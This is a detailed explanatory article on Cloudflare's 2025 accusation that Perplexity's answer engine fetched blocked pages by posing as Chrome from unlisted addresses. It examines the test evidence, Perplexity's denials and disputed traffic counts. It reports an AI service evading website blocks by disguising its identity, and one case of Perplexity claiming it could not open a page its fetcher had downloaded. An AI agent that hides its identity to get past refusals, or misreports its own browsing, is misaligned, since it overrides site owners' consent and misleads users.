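# The 2025 Cloudflare accusation that Perplexity used stealth crawling

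## How websites identify automated visitors, and what Cloudflare alleged

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for websites, accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its software as an ordinary web browser to read pages whose owners had blocked it. Cloudflare made the accusation in a blog post by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Perplexity denied it. The dispute matters beyond the two companies because automated systems send 57.5% of all web requests, according to a Cloudflare count reported in *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, and the share from AI bots is growing. Website owners who want to admit some of this software and block the rest need a way to tell them apart.

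When someone requests a page from a website that uses Cloudflare, the request goes first to Cloudflare's servers, which can answer it, pass it on to the website or refuse it. Cloudflare handles around 20% of global web traffic, according to PC Gamer. It also sells protection against bots. In July 2025, a month before the accusation, it announced a system for blocking AI companies that take pages without permission or payment, according to ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'*.

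Perplexity, founded in 2022, runs an "answer engine". When a user types a question, the software searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds, and uses a large language model to write a reply with links to them. The service depends on live pages, which some publishers don't want to supply. By August 2025, Wired had reported similar behaviour by Perplexity's bots, and Forbes, the New York Times and the BBC had accused the company of reproducing their work without permission. ITPro notes that Perplexity denied those accusations too.

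### What a website learns from a request

When a reader opens a news article in Google Chrome, the browser sends the website's server a short text message requesting the page. One line of that message is the user-agent string, which visiting software uses to identify itself. According to MDN's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, the server can read the application, its version and the operating system from this string. For version 124 of Chrome on a Mac, the string names the Macintosh and its operating system and includes "Chrome/124.0.0.0".

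Much of the rest of a browser's user-agent string remains for historical reasons. Almost every browser's string begins with "Mozilla/5.0", and Chrome's also includes the names of other browser software for compatibility. Google's search crawler sends a shorter string containing "Googlebot/2.1" and the address of a page about the bot. The command-line tool curl sends little more than its name and version number.

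The sender's software writes the User-Agent header, and nothing in the exchange checks whether it is true. Stenberg (2023), the creator of curl, told a mailing list of web-standards engineers that a client can easily send exactly the headers its operator wants. It takes about one line of code to identify a script as Chrome.

The server also receives the IP address that the request came from. This is much harder to fake, because the server sends the page back to that address, so a sender who gave somebody else's would never receive it. But a sender can use a different address. IP addresses come in ranges. Cloudflare's *What is an autonomous system?* gives the example of 192.0.2.0/24, which covers every address from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. Anyone who rents a server from a cloud provider gets an address from the provider's ranges and can soon swap it for another. Proxy services, which relay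 other people's requests, also offer large numbers of addresses.

Operators who want websites to recognise their bots publish the IP addresses the bots use. A website can then confirm that a request in Googlebot's name really comes from Google. But the check can't identify the sender of a request that names no operator and comes from an unlisted address. The sender could be anybody, including a company that publishes a list.

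Every address range belongs to a network. ARIN, the registry that assigns autonomous system numbers (ASNs) in North America, defines an autonomous system in *Autonomous System Numbers* as a group of one or more address ranges under a single routing policy. Each system has its own ASN. Cloudflare's is AS13335, and by some estimates more than 90,000 are in use. Martinho, Cardita and Botto note in *Cloudflare Radar’s new ASN pages* that internet providers, public clouds and governments all have their own, so the ASN helps a website tell a home broadband connection from a data centre. That is a useful hint, since few people browse from data centres. But the ASN is a weak identifier, because many unrelated customers share a big cloud provider's ASN, and any of them can change it by renting from a different provider.

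Services that rent out cloud browsers weaken all these signals at once. TollBit, a vendor that works with publishers, describes companies such as Browserbase and Hyperbrowser, whose browsers an AI developer's software can operate. These browsers usually identify themselves as standard Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and neither that name nor the network they connect from identifies the AI developer. TollBit considers publishers unable to distinguish this traffic from human visits.

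Companies that detect bots have to look for subtler traits, such as how the software sets up its connection or the order in which it sends its headers. A fingerprint is a set of traits that links requests to one source, regardless of the name attached to them. Cloudflare used fingerprinting to attribute the disguised requests to Perplexity. Corral and colleagues described the method as a combination of machine learning and network signals, but did not list the traits.

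### robots.txt

A website owner can also tell automated visitors what is welcome. In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the site of a webmaster named Martijn Koster, and he devised a convention for turning them away, as Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) recalls. A crawler is software that fetches pages on its own schedule, usually to build a search index or, nowadays, a training set for AI. Koster's convention asks the owner to put a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. Three lines are enough:

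```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

The first line names the crawler the rules apply to. The second disallows the whole site, since every path begins with a slash. The third allows one directory, because the longest matching rule takes precedence. Each crawler has to look for its own name in the file. If it doesn't find one, it follows the rules under an asterisk, which stands for all other crawlers. If there is no asterisk either, no rules apply.

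The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records an agreement that most robot authors on a mailing list reached on 30 June 1994. It warns that the standard is "not enforced by anybody". The standard still had no official status in 2019, and developers interpreted it in somewhat different ways. In September 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version, *RFC 9309*, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

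Compliance with robots.txt remained voluntary after it became a formal standard. Koster and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A program can fetch any public page without reading robots.txt. For owners who need to control access, they recommend security measures such as passwords. They also warn that robots.txt is itself public, so listing a private directory there reveals its location.

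Under RFC 9309, a crawler that has downloaded robots.txt MUST follow the rules it can parse, and the name it looks up there SHOULD also appear in the user-agent string it sends. In IETF documents, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that allows exceptions. A crawler that disregards the rules therefore violates RFC 9309, while one that sends a different name departs from a recommendation, though there is no automatic network penalty for either.

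Most site owners use the file anyway. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano analysed July 2025 data from the HTTP Archive, which records how millions of websites are built, and found a robots.txt file on 94% of them, or about 12.2 million sites. Almost 21% of the thousand most popular sites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. PerplexityBot first appeared in these files in January 2024, on 157 sites, and by May of that year more than 100,000 sites mentioned it. These figures measure what owners want but not how far AI companies comply.

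### Firewall rules

A website owner who doesn't want to rely on visitors' cooperation can use a web application firewall (WAF), which examines each request before it reaches the site. Firewall rules can refuse certain requests or challenge them, requiring the visitor to pass a check that a person's browser can complete but most bots cannot.

A website has to recognize a bot before it can block it. The simplest method is to check the user-agent string for the bot's name, but this fails if the bot sends a different string. Checking for published IP addresses fails if the bot uses an unpublished one. Fingerprinting and challenges are harder to evade, but fingerprinting can attribute a request to the wrong source, and challenges also inconvenience human readers.

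Robots.txt and firewalls can interfere with each other. If a firewall blocks all of a crawler's requests, including the one for robots.txt, and returns an error code in the 400s, the crawler may treat the file as unavailable under RFC 9309 and request anything on the site. The firewall will keep blocking those requests as long as it recognises the crawler.

Cloudflare, which runs such a firewall for its customers, also keeps a list of "verified bots", automated visitors that it has checked. Its default settings against bots have historically left them alone, so a place on the list is worth having. Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, in the version of July 2026, sets two conditions:

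- **Honest identification.** The bot declares who it is through a stable user-agent string with a published list of IP addresses, through reverse DNS (a lookup that turns an IP address back into a domain name), or through a cryptographic signature under a proposed standard named Web Bot Auth.
- **Non-abusive behaviour.** The bot obeys robots.txt, keeps to a reasonable rate of requests, and does not evade the preferences of website owners.

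A bot could meet either condition without meeting the other. Cloudflare's earlier, undated *Verified Bots Policy* was less strict about robots.txt. It required search engine crawlers to read the file and asked bots in general to check it "if crawling the whole website". It is unclear what that required of software that fetches a single page.

### Perplexity's two declared fetchers

Perplexity openly operates software of both kinds. PerplexityBot is a crawler that builds the company's search index, while Perplexity-User makes user-requested fetches, getting pages when somebody asks Perplexity a question. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists PerplexityBot under "AI Search" and Perplexity-User under "AI Assistant", and Akamai, another internet infrastructure company, sorts them the same way. According to Cloudflare, requests from Perplexity-User rose and fell in a daily cycle in July 2025, as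 they would if people's questions triggered them. Both are declared fetchers because they name their operator and come from IP addresses that Perplexity publishes.

PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User differ in how they treat robots.txt. On an undated help page, Perplexity promises that PerplexityBot will not index the text of a site that disallows it, though the company may still index the domain, headline and a brief factual summary. Perplexity also says there that outside companies' crawlers help build its index, and that it has updated its agreements with those companies so that their crawlers respect robots.txt too, "particularly for news publisher sites". It makes no such promise for Perplexity-User on that page. The public list of AI bots that Calvano used marks PerplexityBot as respecting robots.txt and Perplexity-User as not respecting it.

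### The accusation and the reply

In its account of 4 August, Cloudflare said customers had complained that Perplexity could still get at their content after they disallowed it in robots.txt and wrote firewall rules against both of its declared fetchers, even though they saw the firewall stopping its bots. Corral and colleagues then ran a test with newly bought websites that no search engine had indexed. They concluded that Perplexity first sends a declared fetcher and, when a website blocks it, tries again under the user-agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac, from IP addresses outside its published ranges and from changing ASNs. They wrote that the software sometimes ignored robots.txt and sometimes never fetched it. They called these undeclared requests "stealth" crawling and reported millions of them a day across tens of thousands of domains.

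Before publishing the post, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots and added the fingerprint of the undeclared requests to a ready-made firewall rule against AI crawlers, which all customers can turn on, including those on free plans. According to the post, customers who already had a general rule to block or challenge bots didn't need to do anything, because Cloudflare's system had scored all the undeclared requests it observed as automated.

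Perplexity's spokesperson Jesse Dwyer first told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a "sales pitch", that its screenshots showed no access to any content, and that the bot in question "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. Perplexity published a longer reply on its blog on 4 or 5 August 2025. CyberScoop linked to it on the 5th, and the technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) quoted it the same day. As *Is Perplexity a Shameless AI Company* (It's FOSS, 2025) paraphrases the reply, Perplexity argued that its assistant visits a page only when a user's question calls for it, and uses the content immediately without storing it or training on it. Perplexity also said that its limited use of Browserbase, a browser-rental company, had confused Cloudflare, which had attributed millions of requests to the wrong source. Montti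 reports in Search Engine Journal that Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of being unable to tell an assistant acting for a user from a malicious scraper.

### Three separate questions

The dispute mixes up three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A website owner can refuse an AI agent access with a firewall rule or a login page, and a court may have to decide what follows when somebody gets around the refusal. According to Goodwin, in *AI search fight*, Perplexity compared its fetches to what a browser or an email client does. In effect, Perplexity was arguing that software may read any page that the person who sends it may read.

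Whether an automated agent must obey robots.txt depends partly on what kind of visitor it is. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, covers crawlers and gives the example of a search engine that follows links from page to page. It mentions browsers only as programs that display a page. A program that fetches one page because a user asked for it resembles both a crawler and a browser, and Perplexity argues that rules for traditional crawlers should not apply to it.

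Another question is whether the agent must identify itself. A user might ask Perplexity about a page on a site whose robots.txt disallows everything. If Perplexity-User fetches that page under its own name and from a published address, it disregards robots.txt but does not hide its identity, and an owner who objects can block it with a firewall rule. If the request identifies itself as Chrome and comes from a rented address, that rule does not match. The owner then has to rely on a fingerprint or challenge every reader who appears to be using Chrome.

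## Cloudflare's test with unpublished websites

Customers complained to Cloudflare that Perplexity was accessing their content despite their robots.txt and firewall rules. Corral and colleagues checked the affected pages and confirmed that the firewall was blocking Perplexity's declared fetchers.

That was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone disguised a crawler. Perplexity could have indexed a customer's pages before the owner wrote the rules, or taken the same text from a search engine's copy or another site that quoted it. To rule out these explanations, Cloudflare needed pages that nobody outside the company had read.

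### The set-up

Put in order, the test that Corral and colleagues describe went roughly like this:

1. Cloudflare bought several new domains, with names similar to testexample.com and secretexample.com. No search engine had indexed them, and Cloudflare says it did nothing that would let anyone discover them.
2. It put content on each domain, along with a robots.txt file that told all automated visitors to stay out of the whole site.
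3. It added firewall rules against both of Perplexity's declared fetchers.
4. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains.
5. It looked at Perplexity's answers and at the requests that had reached the sites.

Perplexity described in detail what was on each domain. The firewall blocked the requests that carried Perplexity's declared name. Other requests carried the Chrome 124 user-agent string and came from changing, unlisted IP addresses on more than one network.

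Stealth crawling is easier to spot on a website nobody knows about, because the site gets almost no other traffic. A request that arrives seconds after somebody asks Perplexity about the site stands out without any fingerprint. On a busy site, a request from Chrome on a Mac is one of thousands, and Cloudflare needs a fingerprint to decide which of them came from Perplexity. The test therefore depends much less on Cloudflare's detection methods than the company's counts of live traffic do.

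New websites do attract unrelated visitors, though. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 new sites received an average of 592 different visitors each over several months, with each combination of user-agent string and ASN counted as one visitor. Most were bots. Seiden and colleagues had submitted their sites to search engines and linked to them from other pages, so Cloudflare's hidden domains should have had far fewer visitors. Still, a single Chrome request proves little unless it arrives right after a question to Perplexity, and Corral and colleagues do not give the times.

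The order of steps 3 and 4 is also less certain than it looks in the list. Corral and colleagues first describe the robots.txt file and Perplexity's answers, and mention the firewall rules on the test domains only afterwards. Only those rules gave Perplexity a reason to hide its name, so if Cloudflare asked some of its questions before switching them on, Perplexity-User could have fetched the pages under its own name. Cui, Zha and colleagues point out in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* that Perplexity openly says this fetcher does not follow robots.txt. Corral and colleagues call the answers unexpected because they had taken "all necessary precautions", but a robots.txt file is no precaution against software whose operator has said it will not obey the file.

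There is also a smaller problem with the complaint that Perplexity's software sometimes never fetched robots.txt. A firewall rule that refuses every request from Perplexity-User also refuses its request for robots.txt, unless the site makes an exception, and Corral and colleagues mention none. But nothing stopped the software from fetching the file through its Chrome requests.

### Blocking the Chrome requests as well

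When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests, Perplexity still tried to answer using other sources, including other websites. These answers were less specific and lacked details from the original pages.

This is probably the best evidence in the post. Cloudflare changed only one thing, blocking the visitor that looked like Chrome, and Perplexity's answers changed. The block would have made no difference to its answers if Perplexity had been working from an index or someone else's copy of the page, or if the Chrome requests had come from unrelated visitors.

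Cloudflare did not say how many questions it asked before and after the block, which makes it hard to judge how strong the comparison is. A language model asked the same question twice may give a detailed answer once and a vague one the next time. The difference could be chance if Cloudflare asked one question before the block and one after, but not if it asked fifty of each. Someone at Cloudflare also judged by reading that the later answers were "less specific". In a stricter test, Cloudflare would have put, say, ten invented facts on each page and counted how many appeared in the answers.

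### ChatGPT on the same test

OpenAI's ChatGPT also reads web pages when its users ask for them, through a declared fetcher named ChatGPT-User. When Cloudflare disallowed the site in robots.txt, ChatGPT-User fetched that file and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the disallow rule and served ChatGPT a block page instead, and it stopped again. Cloudflare saw no follow-up requests under another user-agent string in either case.

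ChatGPT's response to the block page matters most for the accusation of disguise, because it shows that asking an AI assistant about an unknown, blocked website does not in itself cause a visit from something identifying itself as Chrome. It also weakens one part of Perplexity's defence, the claim that Cloudflare does not understand how modern AI assistants work. Daring Fireball cited the ChatGPT result against that claim. ChatGPT is a modern AI assistant that does the same job for the same kind of user, and it stopped when a site refused it access.

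The robots.txt part of the comparison is less reliable. On 28 March 2025, about four months before Cloudflare's post, Cui and colleagues ran a similar check on their own server. They used robots.txt to bar ChatGPT-User from one directory, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside it. In their log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then, within the same second and from the same IP address, the barred page. The server delivered both. OpenAI's documentation at the time stated that ChatGPT-User would obey the file.

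Cui and colleagues told OpenAI what they had found, so OpenAI may have fixed the fault before Cloudflare ran its test, or the behaviour may vary from one request to the next. OpenAI has since changed its policy on such fetches. Whatever the explanation, Cloudflare was too generous in presenting ChatGPT as a model of obedience to robots.txt. But ChatGPT-User identified itself both times in the March 2025 log, and a site owner could have blocked it with a firewall. The log therefore doesn't weaken Cloudflare's comparison of ChatGPT and Perplexity on disguise.

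Cloudflare also tested Perplexity and ChatGPT slightly differently, applying robots.txt and the firewall together for Perplexity but one at a time for ChatGPT. It doesn't report a run in which it clearly gave Perplexity only the robots.txt file, so the experiment can't separate Perplexity's response to the file from its response to the firewall.

### What each explanation predicts

There are at least four ways in which the content of the test sites could have reached Perplexity's answers. Each would leave different traces.

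| Explanation | What the logs should show | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Declared fetch: Perplexity-User got the page under its own name | A successful request from Perplexity-User, from a listed address | Full detail, but none once the firewall refuses Perplexity-User |
| Earlier indexing: Perplexity had stored the page before the rules existed | A visit some time before the question, and no need for a new one | Full detail, perhaps out of date, whatever the site now blocks |
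| Another site's copy: Perplexity found the text elsewhere | A visit by whoever made the copy, and no need for one by Perplexity | As much detail as the copy has, whatever the site now blocks |
| Undeclared retry: Perplexity came back as Chrome after a refusal | A refused request from Perplexity-User, then a successful one as Chrome from an unlisted address | Full detail, which disappears once the site blocks the Chrome requests too |

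A declared fetch fails as an explanation wherever the firewall rules were in force, because the firewall refused those requests.

If Perplexity accurately summarizes a site the day after the owner blocks it, the summary may come from earlier indexing or an existing copy of the text. Seiden and colleagues gave every visitor to their websites a slightly different version of the text, with its own invented names and places, and then asked AI chatbots about the sites. Perplexity's answers repeated some details that only PerplexityBot had received and others that only Google's crawler had received, although Perplexity had not publicly documented that it used text collected by Google. After Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline, Perplexity still repeated both kinds of detail one week and two weeks later.

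Cloudflare's use of new domains largely rules out both possibilities. PerplexityBot could not have read the sites freely at an earlier date, and no search engine had a copy to pass on. Perplexity's answers also lost detail after the second block, when it fell back on other websites, which suggests that none of those websites had a copy either. If one had, Perplexity would have found it and its answers would have stayed as good as before.

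The remaining explanation is an undeclared retry, which fits everything Cloudflare reports. The page must have reached Perplexity from the Chrome visitor, but that visitor need not have been running on Perplexity's own machines. An outside supplier, such as the browser-rental company Browserbase, could have made the second request on Perplexity's behalf. Perplexity's first response, that the bot "isn't even ours", might then be true in a narrow sense, though the site owner would be no better off. The test is good evidence that Perplexity's answers used pages obtained through undeclared requests, but weaker evidence about who owned the computers that sent them.

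### Disguise after a block

Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the test domains, so Perplexity visited each site only after someone had mentioned it. Every fetch that followed was user-requested, with a Cloudflare employee as the user. *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity's long reply to the accusation, describes its software as working this way.

So the experiment does not show bulk crawling, meaning disguised software that browses the web on its own schedule. To test for that, Cloudflare could have linked its new domains from a few public pages and written the same firewall rules, without asking Perplexity about the domains. Visits with the same fingerprint would then have been evidence of crawling. Corral and colleagues report no such unprompted visits to their test domains. In the same passage, they write that they saw the activity across tens of thousands of domains, but that claim rests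 on fingerprinting live traffic, not on the experiment.

Whether a person asked for the page hardly matters to the question of identity, though, because an owner who writes a firewall rule against Perplexity-User is refusing the fetches that people ask for. Perplexity's argument that an assistant is not a crawler might explain why Perplexity-User ignores robots.txt, but not why the software would change its name after a site has blocked it. Defending that would take a further argument, perhaps that a website has no right to treat a person's assistant differently from a person's browser. Perplexity comes close to this in its reply when it warns of a "two-tiered internet", in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of the tools people use. But it never defends changing names, because it denies that the disguised traffic was its own.

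### What Cloudflare did not publish

The published evidence consists of two user-agent strings, several images and a description in prose. Corral and colleagues attached no data to the images. A reader who wanted to check the experiment would miss quite a lot:

- The number of domains and the number of questions. Corral and colleagues write of "multiple" domains and do not count the questions at all.
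- The real domain names, the full text of the pages and the exact wording of every question. Without the text, nobody can judge how closely an answer matched it.
- The server logs. The time between a refused request from Perplexity-User and the Chrome request that followed is the heart of the accusation. A gap of one second would be very hard to explain away, and a gap of two days would mean little.
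- The IP addresses and ASNs. Other people could have looked up which companies they belonged to.
- The dates of the runs and any repeats. It would help to know whether every blocked question led to a Chrome request or only some did.
- The traits that make up the fingerprint.

Cloudflare had an obvious reason to keep its detection method private, since publishing it would show others how to disguise their crawlers better. Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour to change as soon as their post came out. The same reason may apply to some of the addresses, but it doesn't apply to the number of questions or the timestamps from a handful of test websites that were no longer needed. Cloudflare could have settled much of the argument by releasing ten lines of its logs.

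### Perplexity's objections

Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had "conveniently obfuscated their methodology" and had declined to answer questions from Perplexity's teams. The complaint about the method is fair. Corral and colleagues gave only domain names "similar to" the real ones. Perplexity presumably has records of what people ask it, so with the real names it could have looked up Cloudflare's questions and traced what its own software did next.

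Perplexity's other technical objection was that Cloudflare's diagram of the sequence of requests "bears no resemblance to how Perplexity actually works". Perplexity did not say in its reply which part was wrong or provide a corrected version. Cloudflare captioned the diagram as a workflow "based on observations", so its engineers had inferred it from the requests they could see. Such a diagram might well be wrong about Perplexity's internal workings but right about the order of the requests.

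A larger gap in the reply is that it doesn't explain how the contents of the test websites got into Perplexity's answers. Nearly all of its technical argument is about Cloudflare's daily request totals, and the accuracy of those totals has no bearing on what happened when Cloudflare asked Perplexity about a few websites that nobody else knew existed. In the long reply, Perplexity neither offered an innocent explanation nor denied that the answers contained anything from the pages.

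Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer had made such a denial earlier, when commenting on Cloudflare's screenshots, as CyberScoop reported. Corral and colleagues say the opposite. The long reply does not repeat Dwyer's point or mention the screenshots.

Even a screenshot of Perplexity telling a user that it could not open a page would prove less than Dwyer suggests. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, an undated account of a test on 12 assistants, describes a case in which Perplexity claimed it had no access to a page that its fetcher had downloaded, according to the server log. An assistant's statements about its own browsing are poor evidence for either side. An accurate description of a page that exists nowhere else is much better evidence, because the details must ultimately come from that page.

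### Attempts by others

Nobody outside Cloudflare appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment, with new domains, firewall rules against both declared fetchers, and a question to Perplexity. This is a little surprising, because a domain costs a few dollars a year and anyone who runs a server could do the rest in an afternoon.

The closest precedent for Cloudflare's test came in 2024, when MacStories, a website about Apple products, set its server to refuse the user agent that Perplexity named in its documentation. The rule worked on OpenAI, which returned an error, but Perplexity still reached the site because its requests didn't use that user agent. Robb Knight, who had written the server code, published the finding in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent* (2024). He wrote that Perplexity was using headless browsers, which programs run without a visible window. He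 couldn't block them by IP address either, since they appeared to come from outside Perplexity's published ranges.

Knight's finding is close to what Cloudflare reported more than a year later, including the contrast with OpenAI. It came from people with no bot-blocking service to sell, so Dwyer's objection that Cloudflare's post was a sales pitch doesn't apply to it. Cloudflare added a test on unknown domains, whereas MacStories was an established public website. It also added the claim that a declared request came first. Knight's finding makes Cloudflare's account easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm that Perplexity was still doing the same thing in August 2025.

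Later tests have been more favourable to Perplexity, but they did not repeat Cloudflare's firewall block. Search Engine World gave each assistant two secret web addresses, one of which robots.txt disallowed, and put a unique reference number on every page to confirm visits. Perplexity-User identified itself by name, used a listed IP address, and did not fetch the disallowed page. The site had no firewall rule against it, however, so the test did not show how Perplexity responds to being blocked. Search Engine World also ran only one round of tests, on one site. Cloudflare had predicted that the behaviour would change once its post was published, so later compliance is weak evidence of how Perplexity behaved in July 2025.

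Seiden and colleagues questioned chatbots in March and April 2026, in an experiment using websites that were open to everyone for the first two months. Six of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers repeated text that the sites had served to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. Perplexity was not among the six, but it had no reason to disguise itself on sites that let PerplexityBot in. Seiden and colleagues say they did not test sites that had a restrictive robots.txt from the start.

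Their method would nonetheless be the right way to repeat the test. Suppose a blocked website shows Perplexity-User nothing, shows a Chrome visitor from one network that the owner grew up in Larrymouth, and shows a Chrome visitor from another network that it was Karenmouth. If Perplexity then answers "Larrymouth", the answer identifies the request that supplied it, without relying on a fingerprint. Seiden and colleagues drew each invented detail from at least a thousand possibilities, so they put the odds of two details matching by accident at about one in a million. They note that a company like Cloudflare could easily use the technique on a large scale.

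## The request counts and who sent the requests

Cloudflare's test covered only a few websites. To show that the behaviour was common, Corral and colleagues also reported daily request counts from live traffic. They counted 20 to 25 million declared requests under the name Perplexity-User, and they attributed to Perplexity another 3 to 6 million undeclared requests across tens of thousands of domains.

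If both totals are right, Perplexity hid its name in 11% to 23% of these requests (3 million out of 28 million at the low end, 6 million out of 26 million at the high end). Perplexity did not dispute the larger total, only the suggestion that those requests were scraping, so the argument is about the 3 to 6 million requests.

Corral and colleagues gave no dates for the counts and did not say how many of the undeclared requests followed a refusal. If each undeclared request was a single retry after a website had refused Perplexity-User, then websites must have refused between 12% and 30% of Perplexity-User's requests. Cloudflare could have checked this range against the true rate, because its servers carry out the refusals.

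### How a fingerprint assigns requests to a source

Cloudflare's engineers could have repeatedly asked Perplexity about a test site, recorded the Chrome requests that arrived, and identified a combination of technical traits, or fingerprint, that those requests all shared. They could then have searched live traffic for that fingerprint and counted every match. Cloudflare's actual procedure may have differed, but any fingerprinting method has to use a few known requests to identify millions of unknown ones.

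The count's accuracy depends on how distinctive the combination of traits is. Most of the traits come from the software and the network, not from the company that wanted the page. Browserbase rents similar browsers to all its customers, so a fingerprint learned from a browser that Perplexity rented might also match one rented by another customer. The count could then include requests that had nothing to do with Perplexity.

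Machine learning also adds some uncertainty. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, explain that Cloudflare labels a request as definitely automated when it matches a known fingerprint or meets another fixed test, and as likely automated when a predictive model gives it a high score. Both labels concern whether software sent the request, and it is harder to determine whose software it was.

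Corral and colleagues' firmest statement about the live traffic has the same limit. They say Cloudflare's system scored all the undeclared requests as automated, and that the software behind them could not pass Cloudflare's challenges. That is decent evidence that the count did not include ordinary people using Chrome. But Browserbase's other customers also send automated requests, so some of the requests counted may have been theirs.

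Cloudflare had a better way to tell Perplexity's requests from those of Browserbase's other customers. Perplexity's retries should arrive soon after a website has refused Perplexity-User the same page, and should be concentrated on websites that block Perplexity. Browserbase's other customers have no reason to produce either pattern. Corral and colleagues write that the software changed addresses in response to blocks, so they may have checked for these patterns, but they published no figures on them.

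### From "isn't even ours" to Browserbase

Perplexity's first responses were short. Tech.co's *Cloudflare Says Perplexity’s AI Bots Ignore No-Crawl Directives* reports that a spokesperson told The Verge the post was a "publicity stunt" with "a lot of misunderstandings." Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules* reports that, after the "sales pitch" remark, Jesse Dwyer claimed in a follow-up email to TechCrunch that the bot "isn't even ours."

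In its long reply, Perplexity wrote that Cloudflare appeared to have mistakenly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests of "unrelated traffic" from Browserbase. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for "highly specialized tasks", and for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

These accounts are compatible, since a browser that belongs to Browserbase isn't Perplexity's. But anyone who read Dwyer's email would have thought that Perplexity had no connection with the traffic, whereas Perplexity conceded a small connection in its long reply. Perplexity didn't say what the specialized tasks were, but they could have included opening pages that had blocked Perplexity-User.

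Perplexity's figure of 45,000 requests is between 0.75% and 1.5% of the 3 million to 6 million that Cloudflare attributed to it, so by Perplexity's account at least 98.5% of those requests came from somebody else. The 45,000 also amount to roughly one request for every 500 that Perplexity-User sent openly.

Perplexity repeated Cloudflare's total but gave no evidence that Browserbase was big enough to have sent the rest of the requests. In a press release of 17 June 2025, Browserbase (2025) named Perplexity among more than 1,000 corporate customers and said it had served over 50 million browser sessions so far that year. That is about 300,000 sessions a day, so 3 to 6 million daily requests would be 10 to 20 per session. But Cloudflare handles about a fifth of web traffic. If a fifth of the requests from Browserbase's customers went to sites on Cloudflare, those customers would have sent 15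 to 30 million requests a day in total, or 50 to 100 per session.

That would be a lot of pages for one session, but not a lot of requests, because a browser that opens a single news article often requests dozens of images, scripts and other files. So Browserbase probably could have produced traffic on this scale if Cloudflare counted every file and its fingerprint matched nearly everything Browserbase sent. Perplexity's explanation is possible, but it would mean that Cloudflare, which specialises in classifying traffic, made a very large mistake.

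The two companies may also have counted different things. Perplexity's 45,000 "requests" could be jobs that it gave to Browserbase, each of which made a browser open one or more pages and download all their files. At 67 to 133 file requests per job, 45,000 jobs would produce Cloudflare's total. This explanation is somewhat unlikely, because only some of the files would come from websites that use Cloudflare. Still, neither company defined a request, so comparing 45,000 with 3 million means little until they do.

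### What Browserbase and Cloudflare said next

Browserbase could have cleared up much of this by publishing its daily traffic and Perplexity's share of it, but it does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute. It was in an awkward position because Perplexity was a customer and Cloudflare was about to become a partner.

In late August 2025, weeks after the accusation, Cloudflare put Browserbase in its first group of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* announced the group and quoted Browserbase's chief executive, Paul Klein, in support. In an undated post about working with Cloudflare, Browserbase promised to vouch for its customers' agents cryptographically and complained that websites couldn't tell a trusted agent from a malicious bot. The post didn't mention Perplexity. If Browserbase had backed Perplexity's explanation, it would have been saying publicly that its new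 partner had misread its traffic.

Cloudflare responded to Perplexity in a statement to Information Age, accusing it of "broadening the discussion to all AI agents" to draw attention away from its own actions. That is a fair answer to the parts of Perplexity's reply about the open web and the future of assistants, but it doesn't address the specific claim about Browserbase, which Cloudflare was well placed to check. Cloudflare does not seem to have published a breakdown of the 3 to 6 million requests by network or supplier.

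### If Cloudflare's count is wrong

If Perplexity is right about Browserbase and both companies counted requests in the same way, Cloudflare's total is at least 67 times too high and its claim to have found disguised crawling on a huge scale fails.

The result of the test with unpublished websites would still hold, because the test did not depend on the fingerprint. John Gruber pointed out in Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025) that Perplexity did not try to explain the switch to a generic user-agent string in its response. Perplexity's own figure of 45,000 requests a day is also consistent with the test result, since that many requests could easily include those from a few questions about a few new domains.

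The evidence that Perplexity used stealth crawling is fairly good, but how often it did so is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. Even the smaller figure, which amounts to up to 16 million requests a year, might annoy a website owner who had blocked Perplexity. Nobody outside the two companies knows how many of those requests went to websites that had refused Perplexity.

If the fingerprint mistakenly matched Browserbase's browsers in general, the firewall rule Cloudflare built on it would also have blocked other companies' software because of something Perplexity did.

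### The accusations of June 2024

Perplexity had pointed to an outside company before. In June 2024 Robb Knight, the developer who had written the blocking rule for MacStories, also blocked AI bots on his own website. He then published a post explaining how and asked Perplexity what the post said. In the account that Gruber (2024) quotes, Perplexity summarized the post perfectly, including details it could not have guessed. The user-agent string Knight found was for Google Chrome on Windows 10.

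WIRED confirmed Knight's findings. According to Gizmodo's *Perplexity Is Reportedly Letting Its AI Break a Basic Rule* (2024), WIRED said it had blocked Perplexity's crawler earlier that year, yet Perplexity could still summarise its articles in detail. Both investigations traced visits to an IP address that Perplexity had not listed. Perplexity rents servers from Amazon, and Fortune (2024) reported that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed Amazon was assessing what WIRED had sent it.

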